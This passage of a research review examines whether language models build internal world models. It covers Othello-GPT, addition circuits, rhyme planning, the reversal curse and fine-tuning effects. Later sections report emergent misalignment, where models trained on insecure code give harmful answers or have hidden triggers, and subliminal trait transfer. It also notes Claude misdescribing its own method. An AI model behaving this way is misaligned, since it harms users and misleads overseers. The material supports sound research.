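The Othello results support the same conclusion. Othello-GPT did well on both new tests when trained on random games, and it played almost perfectly even after forced detours. The version trained on championship games failed. Random games include many strange positions that good players avoid, so keeping track of the whole board helps a network more when it is trained on them.

Vafa and colleagues also gave puzzles about seating three people to language models trained on ordinary text. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further statements after both only 21 percent of the time. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this isn't good evidence about current models, but it shows that a model can solve these puzzles without a consistent representation of what the clues allow.

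### Orbits without gravity

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts the paths of planets would learn the law behind them. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets' positions in different solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to continue them. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the positions.

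Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict this force. If it had already represented the quantities in the law, it should have needed little new training. Its predictions were poor, and when a program searched for a formula that described them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

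This comparison is a little unfair. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its own mass, so the network probably couldn't infer that mass from the positions. But it could have worked out the distance, and three of the five formulas leave distance out.

The result supports the idea that a network can predict a process without representing it in a physicist's terms. Johannes Kepler described the planets' elliptical orbits accurately before Newton explained them with gravity, and the network could likewise predict their positions without a general law of force. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to attach new labels to Othello boards. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves, apparently because they had learned to favour the distinctions that mattered for prediction.

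### When prediction requires a board

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) tested more directly how the training process shapes the internal state. It kept the network and the training method the same but changed the rules of Othello. In one variant, players could place a disc next to any disc of their own colour. In another, trapped discs didn't turn over, so each square ended up the same colour in every game. A third combined both changes.

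Probes could read the board accurately in every case, but each simplification made it harder to change the network's predictions by editing its internal representation of the board. This held even in the variant with easier placement, where the legal moves still depend on the colours of all the discs. The clean interventions on standard Othello may therefore not carry over to other domains.

A network can also use one representation of the board for several games. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained one transformer on several variants of Othello. Brodjian and colleagues report that the variants largely shared a single representation, and that probes trained on one variant could edit the network's representation of the board in another.

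The clean interventions and the chess experiment together refute the surface reading for these networks. Counts of which moves follow which don't explain why changing the network's internal representation of one disc makes it predict the legal moves for a board that the text never described. One could still call the internal board a statistical regularity, but that is the learned-distribution reading.

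That reading is consistent with an internal board. The process that produced the Othello text consisted of a board and some rules, and keeping track of the board is a good way to predict the moves. The reading is also consistent with the failures on detours and forces, because a network can predict its training text well without recovering the whole process that produced it. These experiments can't establish how often a model trained on the web has a comparable internal state, since few texts are as strictly constrained by their circumstances as an Othello move is by the board.

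### Must a capable agent have a world model?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove mathematically that if an agent is good enough at choosing actions to achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain an accurate model of its environment.

The environment must have a finite number of states, and the agent must be able to see the current state and get from any state to any other. The probabilities of what each action does must stay constant. The agent itself always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal made up of at most n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate one can extract from the agent's choices, then

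|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90 percent as well as possible, so δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, the estimate is within 0.24 of the true value. With 101 steps, it is within 0.07. For rare events, the error can be large relative to P. When P is 0.01, the error can be larger than P even with 101 steps.

The proof relies on giving the agent choices between goals. For example, a robot might have to choose between two goals for a door it pushes 100 times, either that it opens at most 30 times or that it opens more than 30 times. A competent robot will pick the more likely outcome. An observer can estimate how often the door opens by changing the number 30 and noting where the robot's choice switches. Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a simulated environment with 20 states. It recovered the probabilities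 fairly accurately even when the agent failed completely at some goals, as long as its average performance was good.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything, and it requires less general ability from them. This makes the theorem more relevant to systems that act in the real world, but it still doesn't apply directly to a base model, which predicts text and has no set of goals to achieve. A language model that uses tools to carry out tasks is a better fit, but someone would still have to show that it performs close to the best possible level across the required goals.

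Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. This doesn't imply that a next-token predictor needs none. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move, but predicting it well depended on the state of the whole board.

The theorem is less informative about how a model works inside. It applies to any agent whose choices are good enough, including one that looks up every choice in an enormous table, and it doesn't require the agent to use the extracted model for planning. It also doesn't establish whether the agent learned about its environment from text, rewards or its own experience.

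## How a model adds numbers and plans a rhyme

Addition, like Othello, has exact rules, so researchers can compare what a network computes internally with methods known to work. It was also an early example in the debate over what text alone can teach. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the paper with the octopus, Bender and Koller (2020) gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and collected five continuations. Four gave wrong answers (seven, six, ten and five), and the other treated the words as a line of dialogue in a story. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model trained only to predict strings.

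This was wrong as a prediction about behaviour. The largest GPT-3 model, which was trained only to predict text, scored 80 percent on three-digit addition. Bender and Koller could reply that they were writing about meaning. They introduced the example as a task that requires interpreting language in "the world of arithmetic", and a model might write "eight" without connecting the word to any quantity. But if a right answer wouldn't be evidence of that connection, GPT-2's wrong answers are poor evidence that it was missing.

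### Common numbers and rare numbers

GPT-3 might have memorised its sums. Brown and colleagues argued against this because the exact phrases, with the two numbers joined by "+" or "plus", rarely occurred in its training data. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi and colleagues replied that searching for whole phrases isn't enough. They found that models tended to do better on problems with numbers that were common in the pretraining text than on equally hard problems with rare numbers, even if neither problem was in the text.

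A method that works on any number shouldn't depend on how common the number is, so this was an early sign that familiar text influences arithmetic. It doesn't prove that the model recalls its answers, though, because a network has to learn a vector for each number before it can use it, and it gets more practice with common numbers. A good method of addition would still produce errors if it started from a poor representation of 8,317. Razeghi and colleagues recommended against claiming that a model reasons without first showing that its performance is robust to such effects. But to find out whether a network recalls or calculates, researchers have to look at how it gets its answers.

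### Addition as rotation

Researchers have worked out in full how some small networks trained only on sums do addition. The task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. A typical experiment uses a clock with 113 numbers, which allows 12,769 pairs. Researchers train the network on some of the pairs and test it on the rest.

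According to *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025), Power and colleagues drew attention to such tasks when they discovered "grokking", the long delay between memorising the training sums and solving new ones.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart small transformers that had gone through this change. The networks had turned addition into rotation around a circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the method would add 9 and 5 like this:

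1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour. The 9 becomes 270 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1. The 5 becomes 150 degrees, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5.
2. Combine the angles with the rule cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The matching rule for sines gives 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and 60 degrees. The number 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

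The numbers wrap around automatically, because 270 + 150 is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60.

With 113 numbers, neighbours on the circle are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the runners-up would score 0.998 and almost tie with the right answer. The networks solved this by using several circles at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the number of frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found as three to eight. On a circle where each number is 40 steps further round than the last, neighbours are 127 degrees apart and score −0.61. Adding up the scores from several circles leaves a clear winner:

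score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here c is a possible answer, and the sum runs over the frequencies k. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the method by examining the weights and activations and by deleting parts of the computation for particular frequencies.

Knowing the method also let the researchers track how it developed during training. The network first memorised answers, then gradually built the rotation method while its test results remained poor. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorised answers was drowning out the general method. In the last phase, training removed the memorised part and the test results improved sharply. The jump therefore came from a real new mechanism that had been developing steadily before the test results showed it.

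Something like the surface reading is right for this network early in training but wrong later. A table of which answer followed which pair of numbers has no entry for a pair that never occurred in training, yet the final network gets those pairs right.

The sums don't fully determine the method, either, because two networks trained on the same data can give the same answers but compute them differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies a network ends up with to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights give some frequencies an initial advantage.

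### Many partial rules

A model trained on the web learns arithmetic from prices, dates and homework, scattered among a great deal of text that has nothing to do with numbers. It might not develop one general algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) argues that language models instead use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules.

They classified individual neurons by the rule each seemed to follow. One neuron in a late layer, for example, was classified both as a detector of results between 4 and 6 and as a detector of results with the pattern "005". The number tokens it promoted most were "5", "005" and "05", followed by apparently unrelated numbers such as 948 and 891. This neuron can only push the model towards certain answers when the problem has certain features; it can't add the numbers itself.

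Several such pushes can combine to single out an answer. Suppose that, for a given sum, some neurons push the model towards results from 90 to 99, and others towards results that end in 5. Only 95 fits both. If one group responds weakly to a rare number, the model may answer 94 or 85, so a bag of heuristics could produce errors that depend on how common a number is.

This patchwork of rules resembles the one that Lin and colleagues found in Othello-GPT. It is less general than an algorithm but more general than a list of memorised sums, because one rule about results ending in 5 applies to a tenth of all sums. The rules are about the size and digits of a result that isn't in the prompt, whereas the surface reading would need them to be about which words follow which.

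### How researchers trace one answer

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces particular answers. The researchers used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps between a prompt and the next token. Most single neurons do several unrelated jobs, which makes them poor units for such a diagram, so the researchers used a different unit.

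1. They trained a replacement for the part of each layer that processes every position separately. It imitates that part with 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Many are easy to interpret from the texts that activate them, such as a feature for Texas.
2. For a given prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and added correction terms wherever the replacement's activations differed from the original's.
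3. They calculated how strongly each active feature affected later features and the output, and removed those with little effect.
4. They grouped related features by hand to make a readable diagram.
5. They tested the diagram by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and added those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step inference.

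The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published examples a biased sample of successes that captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The correction terms have no interpretation. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model moved information from one place rather than another. Because a graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The way the researchers apply interventions guarantees some of the results, so they put the most weight on changes in the model's output.

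### 36 + 59

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph had two paths. In the approximate path, features for adding something near 57 led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and from there to a sum near 92. The other path used only the last digits, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gave a sum ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The model has memorised that 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, as most people have. But the table of one-digit sums has only 100 entries, compared with 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so the model memorises the small table and calculates the rest.

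When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The same features were active as before, and the graph showed no sign of that method. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. The learned-distribution reading predicts the model's explanation, since people who explain a sum usually describe carrying. The mismatch between the explanation and the graph also means that a model's account of its own method is weak evidence about the method.

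The last-digit feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, each measurement lasted 38 or 39 minutes. One began at minute 6, and the feature was active as the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. In a list of references, the feature helped to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, in this case 1995, although 1959 appears nowhere in the reference.

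A model could also get that year right from memory, because every article in volume 36 has the same date. So the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9. The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, a year that no reference to this volume should contain. The model was evidently adding, at least in part. The example also suggests why a system trained to predict text would learn to add. Tables, invoices and bibliographies contain hidden sums, and a model that can do them has a lower loss.

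### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

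These features also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the wording in the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". The interventions affected the last word only when they were made at the line break.

The researchers then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems. In 70 percent of cases, the line ended with the injected word, and the model usually wrote a sentence to suit it. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the injected plan overrode the rhyme.

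Injecting a word gives fairly weak evidence of planning, since a strong enough injection might make a model write towards a word that it would never have planned. The "rabbit" and "habit" case is better evidence because the model had activated both candidates itself. It is unclear how often the model plans like this. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the features may have failed to capture its plan.

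### Words the model is ready to say

Later work found similar plans with a different method. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the network's final vectors at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

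J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the vector at position t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's vector at position t′. Combining J with the network's usual conversion of vectors into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations in a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output that token now or later. The lens can therefore list words the model is ready to output, including words it never outputs.

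The researchers can also use the lens to swap one word for another in the model's activations. They exchange the strengths of the two words' directions and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. Most of these experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Task | Swap | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider, ant | 8 | 6 |
| Rhyme for "The soldier marched into the night," | fight, light | the coming fight | the morning light |
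| Name the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish, French | Spanish | French |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish, French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

The couplet is a particularly good test of planning. The swap changed both the rhyme and the word before it, which went from "coming" to "morning", a better fit for "light". The model had apparently used the planned ending to choose the earlier word.

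The method also showed a calculation in progress. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49. In successively higher layers, the top entry in the word list was first 21, then 42 and finally 49. A model that had memorised the answer would not need to calculate 21 and 42. Copying activations between runs confirmed that these values affected the answer in the same layers where they appeared.

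Across 50 factual questions with an unstated middle step, like the one about the spider, swapping the middle step produced the answer that fitted the new one 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth. This is evidence against the objection that the direction for "spider" might already contain a bit of "8", because both swaps should then work in the same layers.

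Other results were weaker. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words across 16 kinds of question, they got the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of number words worked least often. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the directions for words like "seven" may not match its working representation of 7. The lens also finds only concepts whose name is a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to people.

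Anthropic invited several outsiders to comment. Neel Nanda, who also worked on the modular addition and Othello networks, writes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that he finds the evidence for a working memory convincing and that he reproduced the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The replication matters because outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations. But on some Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step, so those cases don't rule out the objection about the spider. Nanda also expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there.

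The harshest criticism concerns the word "workspace", which comes from a theory of human consciousness. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that a method built to find reportable information will naturally find that the information is reportable. He also cites an early, inexact analysis of open models that didn't show the sharp division into layers seen in Sonnet 4.5. These are good reasons to doubt the comparison with the brain, but they barely weaken the claim about the couplet and the calculation, which is only that an unspoken word or number affects what the model writes. Hoel accepts that the work on multi-step reasoning is interesting.

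*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues, is more favourable. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists whose theory inspired the study. They compare the model's false account of carrying the 1 to the way people invent reasons for choices that had other causes.

### Why next-token training can produce a plan

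Training a model to predict one token at a time doesn't stop it from preparing a word it won't write until the end of the line. Training lowers the loss at every position in a text, and later positions can use what the network computed at earlier ones through attention. If storing "rabbit" at the line break makes "like", "starving" and "rabbit" easier to predict, gradient descent will strengthen the weights that store it. Human poets often choose a rhyme before they finish a line, so doing the same should help a model predict their lines.

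The swap in the soldier couplet counts against the surface reading, as do the edits to Othello-GPT's board, because it changed the output without changing the preceding words. The learned-distribution reading is consistent with a model forming a plan that helps it predict text that was itself planned.

The addition results refine that reading. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the answer and the explanation a person would give, but it gets the answer in a way few people would. Like the network that predicted orbits without a law of gravity, it approximates the output of a process without copying the process.

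It is less certain that these abilities came from text alone. The Claude models had all been through further training, which could have created or strengthened the mechanisms. Gurnee and colleagues did find that the representations their lens detects already exist in a base model and affect its output. But they don't report when these representations appear during pretraining, or whether small models have them.

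Not every prediction involves this kind of computation. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero in the most severe version of this test. At most positions in ordinary text, however, the model's predictions changed much less. It still wrote fluently, but its continuations became more generic, for instance when a prediction depended on working out the nationality of the botanist a species was named after.

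## Fine-tuning effects that the training text does not state

Outsiders can't check which texts Claude learned to plan rhymes from, but researchers choose every example in a fine-tuning experiment. In some of these experiments, models failed to learn something that any reader would have learned from the examples, and in others they learned something no reader would find in them.

### "A is B" without "B is A"

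Someone who reads that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne can also say what Uriah Hawthorne composed. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can do this. They had GPT-4 invent celebrity names and descriptions, then paired them at random so that no model could have read about them before. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 others with the description first, each in 30 wordings that kept the same order.

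| Order in the fine-tuning examples | Correct when the question keeps the order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a person's name had come before their description in training and the question gave the description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name. Larger datasets didn't help, and neither did adding other facts stated in both orders.

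A similar failure occurs with real people. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time. When they asked it for the child of each parent it had named, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

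This is some of the best evidence for the surface reading. A table of counts built from the fine-tuning sentences would show that "Uriah Hawthorne" follows "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is", but contain nothing useful about what follows "Uriah Hawthorne". GPT-3 behaved much like that table. The learned-distribution reading suggests GPT-3 should have done better, because people who write that A is B often also write that B is A.

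However, GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt. The failure occurs when a model has to retrieve the fact from its weights, and it depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks in a text. On the same kind of test, GLM got about 80 percent of the reversed questions right and Llama got none. A different way of fine-tuning Llama then raised its score by about 70 points. An explanation of the reversal curse therefore has to include the training objective as well as the facts in the training text.

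In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and may occur in only one order. They got much better results by also training on reversed text, with names kept intact. These tests are from 2023 and 2024, and how badly the curse affects current models is unclear. Asking them about Mary Lee Pfeiffer wouldn't settle this, because many articles about language models now name her son.

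### A city known only by its distances

A model can also learn something that none of its examples contains. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. That distance places City 50337 somewhere on a circle on the globe, and two or three more distances would determine its location. The model learned that City 50337 was Paris, although each example contained only one measurement.

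The other hidden places were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and the model got about 5,000 examples for each. To make guessing harder, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances. They then asked about the hidden places without putting distances in the prompt or letting the model write out any reasoning.

GPT-3.5 named the right city 56 percent of the time. It could also combine the city's identity with facts learned before fine-tuning. When it had to choose the typical food of City 50337 from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57 percent. Its average error on new distances to faraway cities was 283 km.

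The model apparently inferred the locations during fine-tuning, since GPT-3.5 essentially failed when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead. One plausible explanation is that the network already had a representation of Paris that gave roughly the right distances, so the easiest way to lower the loss was to make its representation of City 50337 similar to that of Paris.

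GPT-3.5 did less well on other tasks. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, it could often write down a simple function such as x + 14, but it struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. When each set of examples came from one of two unnamed functions, it identified the pair poorly, though better than chance. It distinguished a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time from one that lands heads 70 percent of the time only by tending to give the correct answer a higher probability. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

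The models could also invert some functions, giving x for a value of f(x), although the fine-tuning text always put x first. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because the functions are simple and the models had already learned about inverse functions in pretraining. Nothing a model learned in pretraining relates to an invented composer in this way.

The surface reading explains little of this result, because "City 50337" never occurs near "Paris", "France" or "baguette" in the examples, and the noise makes it hard to match the distances with memorised ones. The learned-distribution reading explains it well, because the distances were all generated from one fixed place on the Earth, and a model that identifies the place can predict all of them.

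### Insecure code and the kind of author who writes it

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The researchers named this "emergent misalignment", where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

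The rate depends on the questions. It was about 20 percent on eight questions that the researchers had chosen for their interesting results, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). It was 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance, which is a better estimate of how far the behaviour spreads.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither produced the effect. Insecure code alone therefore wasn't enough to make the model give harmful answers, and the reason for writing it mattered.

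A common explanation is that the model infers what kind of author would write its fine-tuning examples. A person who puts a hidden flaw in a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, whereas a teacher who demonstrates the same flaw probably isn't. Training that makes the model write more like a malicious person will also change its output about money, medicine and power. This explanation resembles the Bayesian account of in-context learning, except that the result of the inference is stored in the weights.

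*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025) tested this by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and removing it after training. The resulting models still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer harmful answers elsewhere. An irrelevant instruction had no such benefit. Tan and colleagues think the instruction "explains away" the malice, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. But they also produced some misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model treats even these tastes as a sign of bad intent, which makes their explanation less convincing.

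#### Personas inside the network

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the inferred author in the model's activations. They began by showing that bad advice has the same effect as bad code. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. This is hard to explain by word association, because words about brake pads rarely appear with words about bank robbery.

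They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, to find what fine-tuning had changed. They identified ten features, out of 2.1 million, that strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

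Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it give harmful answers, and subtracting the feature from misaligned models made them behave better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned many such personas in pretraining. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the personas that would give wrong answers, because that lowers the loss, and this strengthens their other traits too. Just 35 training steps on secure code almost eliminated the misalignment.

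Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62 percent of an aligned model's answers harmful. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

#### How general the effect is

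Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it much less consistently in open models. They fine-tuned each of 12 models on secure and insecure code with two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large models, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports the effect in four large models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B.

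Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect an avoidable result of training for too long. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, they could have stopped training before it became significant, when the model was already at least 90 percent of the way to learning the coding task. This finding is useful to developers, but it doesn't explain why extra training on code would make a model hostile.

The effect is also difficult to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rate of misalignment depends on the judge and its thresholds, and that fine-tuning can damage a model's abilities in ways that may look like misalignment. Two models with the same rate may also misbehave in quite different ways.

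The control that gave an innocent reason for the insecure code looks weaker than it did in 2025. Dubiński and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples gives harmful answers if the test question mentions an educational purpose. They found similar triggers in other models. For example, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful answers. It gave harmful answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 25 percent of the time when it had to format its answer as a Python string.

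If the model had taken the educational reason as a full explanation for the insecure code, no trigger should have made it write like a malicious author. The model may instead have learned to write as different characters in different contexts. That still fits the learned-distribution reading, since people also write differently in different settings, but the relevant text includes the stories and arguments from pretraining, which the fine-tuning examples brought out. The surface reading can partly explain the Python trigger, because the format resembles the training examples, but it doesn't explain why answers in that format should be about harming people.

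### A preference passed on through numbers

The most surprising of these effects is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A "teacher" model has some trait, such as a love of cats, and produces data that have nothing to do with it. A "student" model trains on the data and acquires the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

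1. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune the student, a copy of the original model, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often says that it's the cat.

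No person could find any reference to cats in the numbers. Cloud and colleagues also found that the trait mostly did not pass between models built on different base models, which would be strange if the numbers contained a hidden message that any capable model could decode.

#### Why a copy learns more than the numbers

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with an argument about gradients. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights θ₀, and changing the teacher's weights by a small amount ε in the direction d makes its answers favor cats. The teacher's weights are now θ₀ + εd. Let J be the table of how much each output on the number task changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs on that task then change by about εJd.

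The student now takes one step of gradient descent, of size η, to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If the loss is half the squared difference between the two, the step s and its component along d are

s = ηε JᵀJd

s · d = ηε ‖Jd‖²

The last expression contains a square, so it can't be negative. If the teacher's change affects the numbers at all, learning them moves the student's weights partly in the direction that gave the teacher its preference for cats. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a small enough step of this kind brings the student closer to the teacher even if the trait is absent from the examples.

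A toy network with two weights, a and b, shows why the student has to be a copy. Suppose its score for some number is a + b, its preference for cats is a, and both weights start at 0. The teacher has a = 0.1 and b = 0, so both values are 0.1. The student trains only on the number score. Gradient descent raises a and b equally until each is 0.05, which gives the student half the teacher's preference for cats. In a different network, the preference for cats might be a − b, and the same training would leave it at 0.

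The argument covers one small training step, and it doesn't apply to a teacher that has only received an instruction, because that teacher's weights haven't changed. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) addresses the first gap with small networks trained on handwritten digits, and reports that the student's updates stay aligned with the trait over many steps.

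#### The same numbers, different students

Different models can learn a preference to very different degrees from the same training text, which suggests that text alone does not explain their behaviour. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that had been told to love cats wrote a million number sequences, and a Qwen student and a Llama student both trained on them. The Qwen student then named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

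Skills can pass between models in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered general instructions, and a student copy trained on the answers became much better at counting letters, scoring 59.8 percent in the best setup. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5 percent, about the same as before, although it reached 80.9 percent when trained directly on letter counting.

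Qwen, Llama and Nemotron differ in many ways, including their pretraining text, so one could still argue that text explains everything if it includes the pretraining text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separated these factors with small base models. The researchers trained many students on numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference for it than every student in a control group. The table also gives the median increase in the animal's probability among those students. "Different data" means the same text in a different order for Pythia and a different corpus for OLMo.

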